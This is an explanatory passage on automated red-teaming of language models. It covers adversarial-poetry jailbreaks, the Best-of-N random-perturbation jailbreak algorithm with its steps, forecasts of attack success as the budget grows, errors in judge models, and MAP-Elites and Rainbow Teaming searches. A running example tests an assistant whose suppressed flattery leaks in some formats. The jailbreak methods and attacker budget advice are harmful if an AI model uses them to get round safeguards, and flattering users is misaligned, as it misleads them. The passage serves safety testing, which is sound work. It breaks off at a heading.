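In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues tested 1,200 harmful requests both in their original form and rewritten as verse. The requests came from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and were spread evenly across 12 kinds of hazard. The researchers had a language model, deepseek-r1, write the verse versions. They told it not to add to the harmful content and gave it five hand-written poems as examples of style. They then sent each version once to each of 25 models from nine providers, with default safety settings. Three judge models assessed each reply by majority vote.

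| Provider | ASR, prose | ASR, verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% |
| All 25 models | 8.08% | 43.07% |

Each request had one try in each genre, so extra tries can't explain the difference. The same paper gives a rate of 62% for 20 hand-written poems, but those poems cover a different set of requests, so that rate shouldn't be compared with the 8.08%.

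The check on meaning was fairly weak. Bisconti and colleagues discarded the under 1% of poems that had drifted out of their hazard category, but a poem can stay in its category and still ask for something vaguer. The rewriting also introduced metaphor and imagery, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of metre or line breaks. All three judges were among the 25 models tested, and one of them had written the poems. However, human annotators labelled 600 of the replies, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement with the judges. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) noted that the study had not yet been peer reviewed. These weaknesses make the exact figure uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a fivefold rise.

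The low rates are harder to interpret than the high ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 2.27% of the prose requests and only 0.60% of the poems. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may sometimes fail to work out what a poem is asking for. If so, some of the replies counted as safe don't show whether the model would refuse a request it understood. One of the paper's examples of a safe reply only observes that the poem describes a process metaphorically.

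Changing the form of a request can make a model's behavior safer or less safe. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested 370 harmful requests, each in five forms, on five models. Of 20 tests of individual changes, six found a difference that remained significant after statistical correction, and most of those changes made the model safer. Yet 5–13% of the requests, depending on the model, drew a safe reply in the plain form and an unsafe one in some other form. Asking the plain version five times produced no new unsafe replies, but this control offers limited reassurance because the researchers ran it at temperature 0, the least random setting, where a model mostly repeats itself.

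### Hard cases for the definition of a leak

It can be difficult to decide whether a reply contains praise at all, and whether the requested format calls for it.

An ode to the chair-rental plan may call it magnificent, just as a birthday ode may praise the user. If the user asks for an assessment in verse, the same word is a leak, because verse doesn't require praise. To tell the two cases apart, a tester can ask whether a competent writer with a low opinion of the plan could fulfil the request honestly. Such a writer could write a sceptical sonnet but would struggle to write a sincere ode. Praise is excused only inside the ode, so a note underneath saying that the idea really is brilliant is a leak.

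In fiction, whether praise counts as a leak depends on who is speaking and what the user asked for. If the user requests a scene in which a courtier flatters the plan's inventor, the scene should contain flattery. But if the user asks for two accountants discussing the costs, and both call the plan a stroke of genius, nothing in the request explains the praise, so it should count as a leak. A scene with one admirer and one sceptic is less clear, and the judge would have to read all of it to see whether it portrays the admirer as right or as foolish.

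Letters have conventions that resemble praise. A French business letter may close by assuring the reader of the writer's distinguished sentiments, but this isn't praise in Vennemeyer and colleagues' sense because it doesn't evaluate anything. "Thank you for your outstanding proposal" does evaluate the proposal, and no convention requires the word "outstanding".

The assistant might also write, "To call this 'a brilliant concept' would be to ignore the free benches." This reply is not a leak, because it quotes the praise in order to reject it, but simple judges count it as one. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of automated security testing, describes a test program that reported many successful jailbreaks. When people read the replies, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, and the scorer had reacted to the phrase. However, if the assistant writes that any investor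 would call the plan "a brilliant concept" and leaves it there, the reply is a leak because it passes on the compliment.

Encoded replies need to be decoded before they are judged. A judge that can't read Morse code will probably find no praise in any Morse reply, and the developers may then wrongly conclude that this whole group of formats produces no leaks. For a standard code, a small program can do the decoding, and the judge can assess the plain text. If that text is garbled, the test gave no result. Replies in foreign languages need similar treatment. The multilingual tests that Lin and colleagues describe end by translating the replies back into the original language. Translation can add or remove warmth, so for a behaviour like flattery, a fluent reader should check the borderline cases.

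### Judge errors over many variants

False flags build up with the number of variants, so a long search can give misleading results even with a judge far more accurate than the earlier one, which had a 2% error rate. If the judge wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean replies, again with independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag in 1,000 variants is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A search of that length would report an ASR of about 63% for an assistant that never praises anyone without reason. To keep that figure below 5%, the judge could wrongly flag only about one clean reply in 20,000.

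*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives a related rule for systems that generate N answers and submit one that a checker accepts. The damage from false acceptances is at most N times the checker's average false-positive rate, so when N is small, the system behaves almost as if the checker were perfect.

What a flag is worth depends on how common real leaks are. If p is the share of replies that contain a leak, t the share of leaks that the judge catches, and f the share of clean replies that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct, called the precision, is

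precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If the false-positive rate f is 0.1% and the judge catches every leak, precision is 91% when one reply in 100 leaks, but only 9% when one in 10,000 does. *Agentic Security*, which uses the same formula, estimates that common phrase-matching scorers catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If one reply in 100 is a real success, fewer than 3% of such a scorer's flags are correct.

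The later a search finds its first hit, the more suspicious its operators should be of that hit. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematics, where the share of wrong answers among those an automatic checker had accepted grew with the number of attempts the problem had needed. Judge models underestimated how often accepted answers were wrong.

In practice, a judge's errors cluster on certain requests. According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), almost all of the jailbreaks that one judge reported on the 20 hardest prompts were false, and it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the replies to those prompts. At that rate, 100 tries would produce at least one false flag about three times in four. An average can hide this clustering. If a judge's false-flag rate averaged 0.1% because it was 1% on one request in ten and zero on the rest, a search with 1,000 variants per request would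 falsely flag nearly all of the affected requests and none of the others. The false ASR would be about 10%, compared with 63% if the errors were spread evenly.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers examined 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 of them harmful, a precision of 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but its description of the ratings fits only this reading.) Four other judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, on a balanced selection of these replies. Judges would do better across all replies, because the selection leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. But flagged replies are the ones a search reports. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for precision and the lowest afterwards.

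### Judges and changed styles

Replies from a format search are especially hard to judge because the search deliberately varies their style. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how far style alone can change a verdict. They added a fixed passage, such as a disclaimer or a moral warning, before or after each of 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, leaving the reply itself unchanged. They counted how often each of eight judges changed a previously correct verdict. For comparison, they also gave most of the judges the same text again and measured how often the verdict changed.

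Most judges rarely changed their verdicts, but two had serious weaknesses. When a short refusal came before the harmful text, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", although its verdicts were inconsistent on only 0.5% of the unaltered replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4%. Llama Guard 4, a model built for moderation, changed 12.3% when the added text presented the reply as university course material. Another moderation model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never changed more than 1.2%, which was within its normal inconsistency.

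The largest effects came from passages that made a new claim, which arguably change more than style. Passages that changed only the tone changed about 2% of the two weak judges' verdicts. Adding a paragraph is a much milder change than turning an assessment into verse or a record, so these results don't show how accurate a judge is in a new genre. They do suggest that its error rate in plain prose is a poor guide to its error rate in other formats. *A Coin Flip for Safety* notes that earlier work, including *Know Thy Judge* (2025), found that small changes in style can make judges miss many more harmful replies. Developers therefore need to measure false positives and missed leaks separately in each format.

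### Checking a suspected leak

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and only to the extent that it does. If two judges each wrongly flag 0.1% of clean replies, and their errors are independent, both will flag the same clean reply about once in a million replies. Over 1,000 variants, the false ASR falls from 63% to 0.1%. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's mistakes, it falls only to 39%. Real judges' mistakes overlap a great deal. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that nine leading judge models count for about as much as two independent votes, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

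Changing the judge's instructions can do more than adding another judge. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini shorter instructions that told it to ignore tone and framing and look only for usable harmful content, its error rate fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original instructions had also told it to judge content and not tone, so developers can't predict from the wording whether instructions will work. Developers testing for flattery can't simply copy this remedy, because flattery is partly a matter of tone. They could instead ask the judge whether the reply rates the idea more highly than it deserves.

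Human review is slower but often feasible. With 300 requests, 1,000 variants of each and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a search produces about 300 false flags among 300,000 replies. Hughes and colleagues read every reply that their classifier had flagged. However, their search stopped at the first flag it accepted, so if a person later rejected that flag, the request counted as a failure even though the search had budget left. This made success seem to level off at large budgets for some models. A search should resume whenever a reviewer rejects a hit. Reviewers should also read some unflagged replies in every format to find leaks the judge missed.

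Resampling means sending the same prompt to the target again and judging the new replies. This is much more useful than asking the judge to reread the old reply, because it gives the judge new text. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts on each altered reply, GPT-4o-mini's error rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Several flagged replies are also stronger evidence than one. If half of all flags are wrong, and the errors are independent, one flag gives a 50% chance of a real leak, and five give a 97% chance that at least one is real. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated sampling often suffered less from false positives than a single try, because most of the successful runs contained several harmful replies. Rare leaks still count, and a failure to repeat doesn't prove that the original flag was wrong, because genuine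 hits from Best-of-N often fail to recur.

None of these checks measures how much praise a format would draw from any competent writer. To estimate that, developers can run the same format on a model that never had the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues had such a control in their models trained without insecure code. If the judge flags 6% of the assistant's verse replies and 5% of the control's, the genre or the judge probably accounts for most of the flags. If it flags 30% of the assistant's records and 1% of the control's, the assistant is very likely leaking. For flattery, a suitable model may be hard to find, and developers might have to use human-written assessments instead. The comparison is also imperfect because a judge's error rate can differ between models.

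The opposite control, a model expected to fail, is easier to obtain. Mitra tested a coding model without dedicated safety training, and every strategy succeeded on it, but a judge that looks for refusal phrases may also count gibberish as success. The assistant's developers can use the version from before fine-tuning, which praised nearly everything. If the judge finds no praise in that version's Morse replies, either the model can't flatter in Morse code or the judge can't detect it. A clean result from the fine-tuned assistant in Morse is then not evidence that the fine-tuning worked in that format.

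## Random variation: Best-of-N sampling

The simplest automated search draws variants at random until one works or the budget runs out. Hughes and colleagues introduced the best-known search of this kind, Best-of-N jailbreaking, in December 2024. Newer models have replaced the ones they attacked, but later work on how success grows with the budget starts from their results.

### The algorithm

For a text request, the search works like this:

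1. Start from the original request and apply a random mix of three changes: shuffle letters, switch some letters between upper and lower case, and corrupt a few characters.
2. Send the result to the target model and collect one reply.
3. Ask a judge (GPT-4o, in the original experiments) whether the reply is harmful.
4. If it is, stop and count the request as a success. If not, go back to step 1 with a fresh random mix, and give up after N variants.

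In *Escaping Alignment*, Marco Biroli reimplemented these changes with a single strength setting. At a strength of 0.25, each letter has a 25% chance of changing case, and each word of four or more letters has a 25% chance of having its inner letters shuffled. Each character also has a 2.5% chance of turning into a random letter or appearing twice. A question about the chair-rental plan might become "IS reNtnig out FLodnig chAirs a gOod ideA?"

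Each Best-of-N attempt starts from the original request and does not depend on earlier failures. All the attempts can therefore run in parallel, and elementary probability describes how the ASR grows with the number of attempts. Methods that use the target's replies to choose the next attempt lose this independence but are meant to succeed sooner.

The three changes affect only the surface of the request. They don't specify a form for the answer, such as a record, a poem or a character's speech, so the model answers in its usual form. A Best-of-N result on text therefore shows how a model responds to garbled questions, not how output format affects it. But the loop works with any source of random variants. Hughes and colleagues also put requests into images and varied the font, size, colour and position of the words, and they suggested ciphers and rewording as extensions.

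### Results on 159 harmful requests

Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and tried up to 10,000 variants of each. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one plain attempt per request succeeded for one request (an ASR of 0.6%). The ASR rose to 41% with 100 variants and 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest ASR of the main commercial models, at 50%.

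The researchers redrew each request's recorded attempts in random order 100 times and averaged the results to even out the effect of variant order. On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of the eventual successes came within the first 100 variants. Running 100 variants on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

The 78% figure comes from many more tries than the 0.6% figure, as well as from varied prompts, so either could explain the gap. To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues sent each request 500 times unchanged and compared the results with 500 random variants, using the strongest model from each of three providers. The variants reached ASRs of 24%, 56% and 68%. Dividing these by the reported ratios gives roughly 7%, 3% and 19% for the unchanged prompts. Repetition alone therefore makes some requests succeed, but in this test variation made at least three times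 as many succeed.

### Why random variation helps

When Hughes and colleagues resent each successful text prompt 100 times at temperature 1, only about 30% of the replies were harmful. The rate was 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They found no clear relationship between the changes that worked and the subject of the request. They concluded that Best-of-N succeeds by adding variance to the input and exploiting the randomness of the model's output, not by discovering patterns that reliably produce harmful replies.

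A repeat rate of 30% is too low for a dependable jailbreak, but it is very high compared with the success rate of a random variant on a difficult request. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If all variants were equally effective, a successful prompt would work again once in 1,000 tries. If one variant in 300 works 30% of the time and the others never work, the average is still one in 1,000, but a successful prompt works again 30% of the time. Real variants won't divide so neatly, but the repeat rates suggest that variants of the same request differ enormously in how well they work, and that a first success usually depends on both finding an effective variant by chance and getting a lucky reply to it.

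The randomness of the reply matters less. At temperature 0, where a model's output hardly varies, the ASR after 10,000 variants was 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1, depending on the model. Resampling an unchanged prompt at temperature 0 achieved almost nothing.

Variance can't be the whole explanation, though. If each variant gets one reply, the chance that an attempt succeeds is the average success probability over all variants. As Biroli points out, the spread around that average has no further effect on the ASR. Random variation can beat resampling on a given request only if it raises the average. It probably does so because the unchanged request's success probability is so close to zero that the few variants that do much better outweigh any that do worse.

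The evidence that successful variants have nothing in common is also fairly weak. For text, Hughes and colleagues showed models lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts and asked them to describe each list. The models' descriptions revealed no difference, but models might easily miss one. Biroli instead trained a simple linear predictor to estimate how often a variant would succeed, using the target model's internal activations after it read the variant. On requests left out of the training, the predictor accounted for about two thirds of the differences in success rate between variants in two Qwen models. It failed on the raw input and worked best on activations from later layers.

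He then nudged the random changes in the direction the predictor indicated. This raised the success rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, while a nudge twice as large in a random direction left it at 5.9%. These experiments added numerical noise to the model's representation of the words rather than scrambling the spelling, so the results may not carry over fully to Best-of-N on text. They do suggest that successful variants share something specific, even if a reader can't see it.

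### From one request to many

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a request succeeds. N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, the formula given earlier. For p = 0.001, this is 9.5% at N = 100, 63% at N = 1,000 and 99.995% at N = 10,000. The success rate stays low over many attempts, then rises to nearly 100% within about one further tenfold increase in N.

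Measured ASRs rise much more gradually because some requests are far harder than others. Suppose that half of the requests have p = 0.1 and the other half p = 0.0001. At N = 100, the search has broken practically all of the easy requests and 1% of the hard ones, so the ASR is about 50%. At N = 10,000 it has broken 63% of the hard requests, and the ASR is 82%. If every request had the average p of about 0.05, the ASR would already be 99% at N = 100. In general,

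ASR(N) = 1 − the average of (1 − p)^N over all requests.

The average has to be taken after computing the power for each value of p. Using the mean of p instead makes a model look much easier to break than it is.

Difficulty seems to depend partly on the request itself. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts each needed, and the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. Correlations with a model that had circuit breakers, a defence that interrupts harmful output from within the model, were only 0.3 to 0.5. So a defence can change which requests are hard as well as how hard they are.

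Unequal difficulty also means that the attack with the higher ASR at N = 1 may have the lower ASR at larger N. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) compares random text variation with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had the higher ASR on a single attempt, but random variation had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, random variation had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

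### Three accounts of growth with the budget

To forecast the ASR at a budget larger than they can run, testers need to know how p is distributed across requests, especially near zero, because nearly all the requests that remain unbroken at a large budget have a very small p.

**The original power law.** Hughes and colleagues did not model p at all. They fitted a curve to the measured ASR:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b).

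On a graph of log(−log(ASR)) against log N, this is a straight line with slope −b. The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000, give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. Each tenfold increase in N then nearly halves −log(ASR), and the ASR at N = 1,000 should be about 62%. Many of the models tested had similar slopes, but the height of the line varied a lot.

When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 1,000 variants and extended it to 10,000, the forecasts for text were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. They were consistently too low for the models that ended with a high ASR. For some models, including GPT-4o, −log(ASR) fell slightly faster than a power law at large N.

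**The Beta-Bernoulli law.** Feng and colleagues assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Each attempt is then a Bernoulli trial, which either succeeds with probability p or fails. The density of Beta(α, β) is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). Multiplying it by (1 − p)^N, the chance that a request survives N attempts, only raises the second exponent by N, so the average has an exact solution:

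share unbroken = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. For large N, the expression is close to CN^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β). When α is small, many requests have p very close to 0, so the unbroken share falls slowly.

This law agrees with the original fit when the ASR is near 1. Write F for the unbroken share, so that ASR = 1 − F. Then

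−log(ASR) = −log(1 − F) = F + F²/2 + F³/3 + …

When F is small, only the first term matters, and −log(ASR) ≈ F ≈ CN^(−α). This is Hughes and colleagues' formula with a = C and b = α. At F = 10%, −log(ASR) and F differ by about 5%. At F = 59%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's value after 100 variants, −log(ASR) is 0.89, so the two laws are no longer interchangeable.

For example, if p follows a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, 10% of requests have p below 0.01 and 1% have p below 0.0001. C is about 0.886.

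| N | Share unbroken | −log(ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 1.099 |
| 10 | 27.0% | 0.315 |
| 100 | 8.8% | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.0089 |

Increasing the budget a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, reduces the unbroken share only tenfold, since 100^0.5 = 10. Over the same range, the last column gives b ≈ 0.51, close to α = 0.5.

To use the law, Feng and colleagues make n attempts at each request and fit α and β to the numbers of successes. They then multiply the unbroken share measured at n by (n/N)^α to forecast the unbroken share at N. They tested this on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. With n = 100, their forecasts of the ASR at N = 1,000 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points.

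A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, was off by 12.04 points. It does badly because it assigns p = 0 to any request with no successes in 100 attempts, and so forecasts that the request will never succeed.

**The drifting exponent.** Biroli argues that the ASR doesn't follow a power law with a fixed exponent. He gives each variant its own success probability, which can be written as

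p = e^(−r − h/T),

with a maximum of 1. Here r is the resistance of the request, whatever the wording. The extra obstacle h depends on the variant, and T is the temperature. Five numbers describe a model under a given kind of variation: the average and spread of r across requests, the average and spread of a quantity that determines the typical size of h, and the correlation between the two.

The success probabilities of different requests, averaged over variants, then follow a roughly log-normal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution. The share of unbroken requests therefore falls more and more steeply on a log-log graph as the budget grows, which means the exponent keeps rising.

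Biroli tested this with up to 10,000 variants of each of 400 requests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exponent rose from 0.33 at N = 30 to 0.49 at N = 100 and 0.89 at N = 3,000. At an exponent of 0.49, trying ten times as many variants would cut the unbroken share to about a third, and at 0.89 to about an eighth. The exponent also rose under a much stricter judge. He then fitted his law and the Beta law to data from 100 variants and forecast the unbroken share at up to 10,000. Across two Qwen models and three ways of labelling the replies, the forecasts from his law were typically off by a factor of 1.25 or less. Those from the Beta law were off by a factor of 1.25 to almost 2.

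If the exponent drifts upwards, forecasts with a fixed exponent should tend to be too low. The earlier results fit this. Hughes and colleagues underestimated the final ASR for the models where it was highest, and nine of the 12 forecasts by Feng and colleagues were below the measured value, while two were above it. Neither team was testing for drift, but their errors and Biroli's measurements together suggest that a fixed exponent is at best an approximation.

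It is a good enough approximation for many purposes. If the true unbroken share is 1% and the forecast is 2%, the forecast is wrong by a factor of two but by only one percentage point of ASR, which is partly why the Beta law looks accurate in one paper and poor in the other. A developer can use either law to predict whether an attack breaks most requests, but the difference matters more when predicting how many requests will remain unbroken under a very large budget.

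Biroli's forecasts also required a lot of sampling. He collected 300 replies to each of the 100 variants, or 30,000 replies per request, to forecast the result of 10,000 attempts. This is a fair test of the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that his law saves testers any work.

### More variants, or more replies to each?

In practice, modelling variants and replies separately is most useful for deciding how to divide a testing budget. Suppose again that one variant of a request in 300 works 30% of the time and the others never work. With a budget of 1,000 replies, trying 1,000 variants once each succeeds 63% of the time. Trying 100 variants ten times each succeeds 28% of the time, and trying ten variants 100 times each succeeds only 3% of the time, because repeated replies are wasted on variants that never work.

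Biroli proves that, in general, an attacker should never ask for more than one reply per variant if every reply takes the same amount of compute. The answer can change when new variants take extra compute. A model has to process each new prompt before it replies, but it can reuse that work for further replies to the same prompt. In one of his examples, processing a prompt takes as much compute as generating a reply, and the best number of replies per variant is about four. The extra work per variant may be greater in format searches, because turning a request into good verse takes far more work than scrambling its letters.

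### The reported exponential crossover

A steeper pattern appears in a 2026 paper from Harvard and MIT. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, varied the number of replies to a fixed prompt, with and without an adversarial string added to it. Without the string, the unbroken share fell as a power of the number of replies. With the string, it fell much faster on weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They describe both cases with one formula:

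share unbroken ≈ Ce^(−μN) N^(−ν),

where N counts replies. Which part dominates depends on the safest requests. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has an appreciable chance of a harmful reply, μ is positive and the exponential term eventually takes over. With the string added, the highest probability of a safe reply from the Llama model was about 0.9. At that level, no more than about 0.5% of requests would survive 50 replies. Halder and colleagues derive the same two regimes from a model borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, in which a stronger attack acts like a stronger magnetic field.

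Biroli replies that a benchmark with a limited number of requests would show an exponential at large N anyway. Eventually the search has broken every request except the hardest, and the expected unbroken share is then the chance that this request survives, which is the exponential (1 − p)^N, divided by the number of requests. When he repeated his analysis on random subsets of his 400 requests, the curve became exponential earlier for small subsets and later for large ones. If the exponential were a property of the model, the size of the subset shouldn't have mattered.

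This is good evidence about his own data, but it doesn't settle what happened in the other experiment. Halder and colleagues got a power law without the adversarial string and an exponential with it, on the same benchmark, so the benchmark's size can't explain the difference alone. Size could still contribute, because a stronger attack makes even the hardest request easier and so needs fewer samples to get through the whole benchmark. Repeating the experiment with the adversarial string on a much larger set of requests would help decide between the two explanations. If Biroli is right, the exponential should begin after more samples.

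For a developer, the dispute is about whether a result extends to new requests. When the attack success rate (ASR) on a list of 300 requests climbs rapidly to 100%, the search has succeeded on even the hardest requests in that list, but there may be harder ones outside it.

### Limits of forecasting

The evidence for a drifting exponent comes from small models. Biroli used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ran the 10,000-variant test on only two of them, both Qwen models. All the requests were in English. Feng and colleagues included a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, but their forecasts stopped at N = 1,000.

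All three accounts also assume that every request breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues offer a version of their law in which some share of requests can never be broken, so the ASR levels off below 100%. A small test can't establish that share, because a request with p = 0.0001 survives 100 attempts 99% of the time and so looks the same as one with p = 0. Nor can the curve be extrapolated if the search has found no successes on any request.

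The results depend heavily on the variations chosen, even with the same model and requests. When Biroli doubled the strength of the noise he added to one Qwen model's input, the median success rate per attempt rose from 0.1% to 4.5%. Stronger noise brought no further increase, and the replies began to lose coherence. He tested only numerical noise and scrambled characters, and he doesn't claim that his law covers paraphrases or other changes of meaning. It is therefore unclear whether any of these laws describes a search over genres and personas.

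A forecast applies only to the kinds of variation that the search samples. Suppose the assistant gives unwarranted praise to one plan in three when it fills in a record, but never does so in prose. Its developers could send 10,000 misspelt versions of the chair-rental question, receive only prose answers and find no unwarranted praise. They would be right to forecast none for a million more misspelt questions, but the assistant would still give unwarranted praise within the first few requests for records.

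The developers would do better to draw at random from the 1,344 variants in the small format space described earlier. A quarter of those variants ask for a record, so each attempt has a 1 in 12 chance of finding praise, and 35 attempts are enough to find it 95% of the time. If the assistant flattered users only in one form of answer, such as a one-page French record in verse with the park-keeper as speaker, the chance per attempt would be 1 in 504, and the developers would need about 1,500 attempts for the same 95% chance. In that case, trying all 1,344 variants once each would find the praise 96% of the time, compared with 93% for the same number of random draws. If the praise appeared only in Spanish, which is not among the options, neither method would find it, however many attempts the developers made.

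## Quality-diversity search: keeping the best prompt of every kind

Random sampling makes no use of earlier results. If the assistant's developers find that a record draws unwarranted praise, they could instead vary that prompt. But the search may then repeat one success and explore little else, as Perez and colleagues' question-writing model did. The developers might collect hundreds of flattering records without learning whether the assistant also flatters people in verse.

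Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping the best prompt it finds of each kind. Samvelyan and colleagues define it with two functions. The fitness f(x) measures how well a prompt x works, which for the assistant means how much unwarranted praise the reply contains. The descriptor function d(x) gives the prompt's kind, such as verse with an accountant as speaker. For each kind z, the search looks for the prompt with the highest f(x) among those with d(x) = z, whereas ordinary optimisation looks for the single prompt with the highest f(x) overall.

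The search produces a collection of prompts, some of which may work badly. Developers still need the whole collection to repair a suppression, because corrective examples seem to work best in the format where the suppressed behavior leaks.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced the quality-diversity algorithm that most red-teaming versions build on. It isn't specific to language models. The user first chooses some descriptors and divides each into a few values or ranges. One combination of values is a cell, and the grid of all cells is the archive. After placing a few random solutions in the archive, the program repeats five steps:

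1. Select a stored solution at random.
2. Mutate a copy of it.
3. Evaluate the copy's fitness.
4. Assign the copy to the cell that matches its descriptors.
5. Store it if that cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant. Otherwise discard it.

Solutions compete only with others in the same cell, so a mediocre letter can survive alongside an excellent poem. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume*, a later paper on MAP-Elites, compares this to ecology, where species in different niches do not compete directly. The letter may also be useful later, since a small change to it could produce something that works very well in another cell. Samvelyan and colleagues call such intermediate solutions stepping stones.

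Mouret and Clune were cautious about performance. They called their experimental data preliminary and asked readers not to draw firm conclusions from it.

### Three iterations by hand

Suppose the developers build a three-by-three archive for the chair-rental question, with genre and persona as descriptors. A judge scores the unwarranted praise in each reply from 0 to 1. They start with two prompts. One asks for a plain explanation from the assistant and scores 0.1. The other asks for a letter from an accountant and scores 0.3.

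In iteration 1, the program selects the accountant's letter and changes the genre to verse. The resulting poem is dry and scores 0.2. The program stores the prompt because its cell is empty, whereas a search for one best prompt would have discarded it for scoring lower than its parent.

**Iteration 2.** The program selects the accountant's verse, changes the speaker to a park-keeper and limits the poem to four lines. The reply calls the plan "the finest thought this park has known" and scores 0.8. The new prompt's cell is also empty, so the program stores the prompt there.

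**Iteration 3.** The program selects the park-keeper's verse and changes the speaker back to the accountant. The matching cell already holds a prompt, but that one lacks the four-line limit. The new prompt scores 0.5 and replaces it. If the new prompt had scored 0.2 or less, the program would have discarded it.

| | Explanation | Letter | Verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 0.1 | empty | empty |
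| An accountant | empty | 0.3 | 0.2, then 0.5 |
| A park-keeper | empty | empty | 0.8 |

The most flattering reply came from a prompt whose parent scored only 0.2. In the third iteration, the four-line limit may have caused the rise from 0.2 to 0.5, but length isn't a descriptor, so the archive doesn't store long and short poems separately. This is a weakness of the method, because a developer who saw only the final grid would not know that length might matter.

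### Rainbow Teaming

In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues adapted MAP-Elites to search for harmful prompts and called the result Rainbow Teaming. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports its use in evaluating and improving the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. Its archive has two descriptors: risk category, such as fraud or self-harm, and attack style, such as slang or role play. With ten of each, there are 100 cells. One iteration works like this:

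1. Select a stored prompt at random, and choose a different cell for its offspring. The choice favours cells whose current prompts have low fitness.
2. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the prompt for the new risk category and then for the new attack style.
3. Discard the rewritten prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's.
4. Send it to the target model.
5. Have a judge model compare the reply with the reply to the prompt already in that cell. The prompt with the more harmful reply keeps the cell.

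Llama 2 70B was both the mutator and the judge. The judge compared each pair of replies several times, in both orders, and the majority verdict decided the winner. This reduces the effect of any bias toward the first reply.

MAP-Elites generates a new solution and then assigns it to a cell, whereas Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and instructs the mutator to write a prompt for it. Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for choosing the cell first: the search needs no classifier to sort prompts, the mutator can't neglect whole categories, and little effort goes to cells that already hold strong prompts. The drawback is that a cell's label records the mutator's instructions, so the search files a prompt under slang even if the mutator failed to include any.

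Changing the risk category changes the request itself, so a format search would leave that descriptor out. Even among the ten attack styles, some are formats and others are tactics for persuading the model:

| Attack styles | What they change | Format? |
|---|---|---|
| Slang, technical terms, uncommon dialects | the variety of language | yes |
| Misspellings, word play | the spelling or phrasing | yes |
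| Role play | the persona | yes, if the facts stay the same |
| Hypotheticals, historical scenario | the setting of the request | depends on the case |
| Authority manipulation, emotional manipulation | the reasons for complying | no |

Hypotheticals and historical scenarios are borderline. Asking for the assessment as a story set in 1900 changes the genre, but asking whether the plan would have made money in 1900 changes the question. Emotional manipulation is easier to classify. A user who says that criticism would be devastating has given the assistant a reason to be kind, so some extra warmth may be appropriate.

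None of the ten styles specifies a layout. A search that used this list on the assistant would probably never generate a prompt requesting a structured record, and could fill all its cells without finding the praise in the comment field.

### Success rates and ablations

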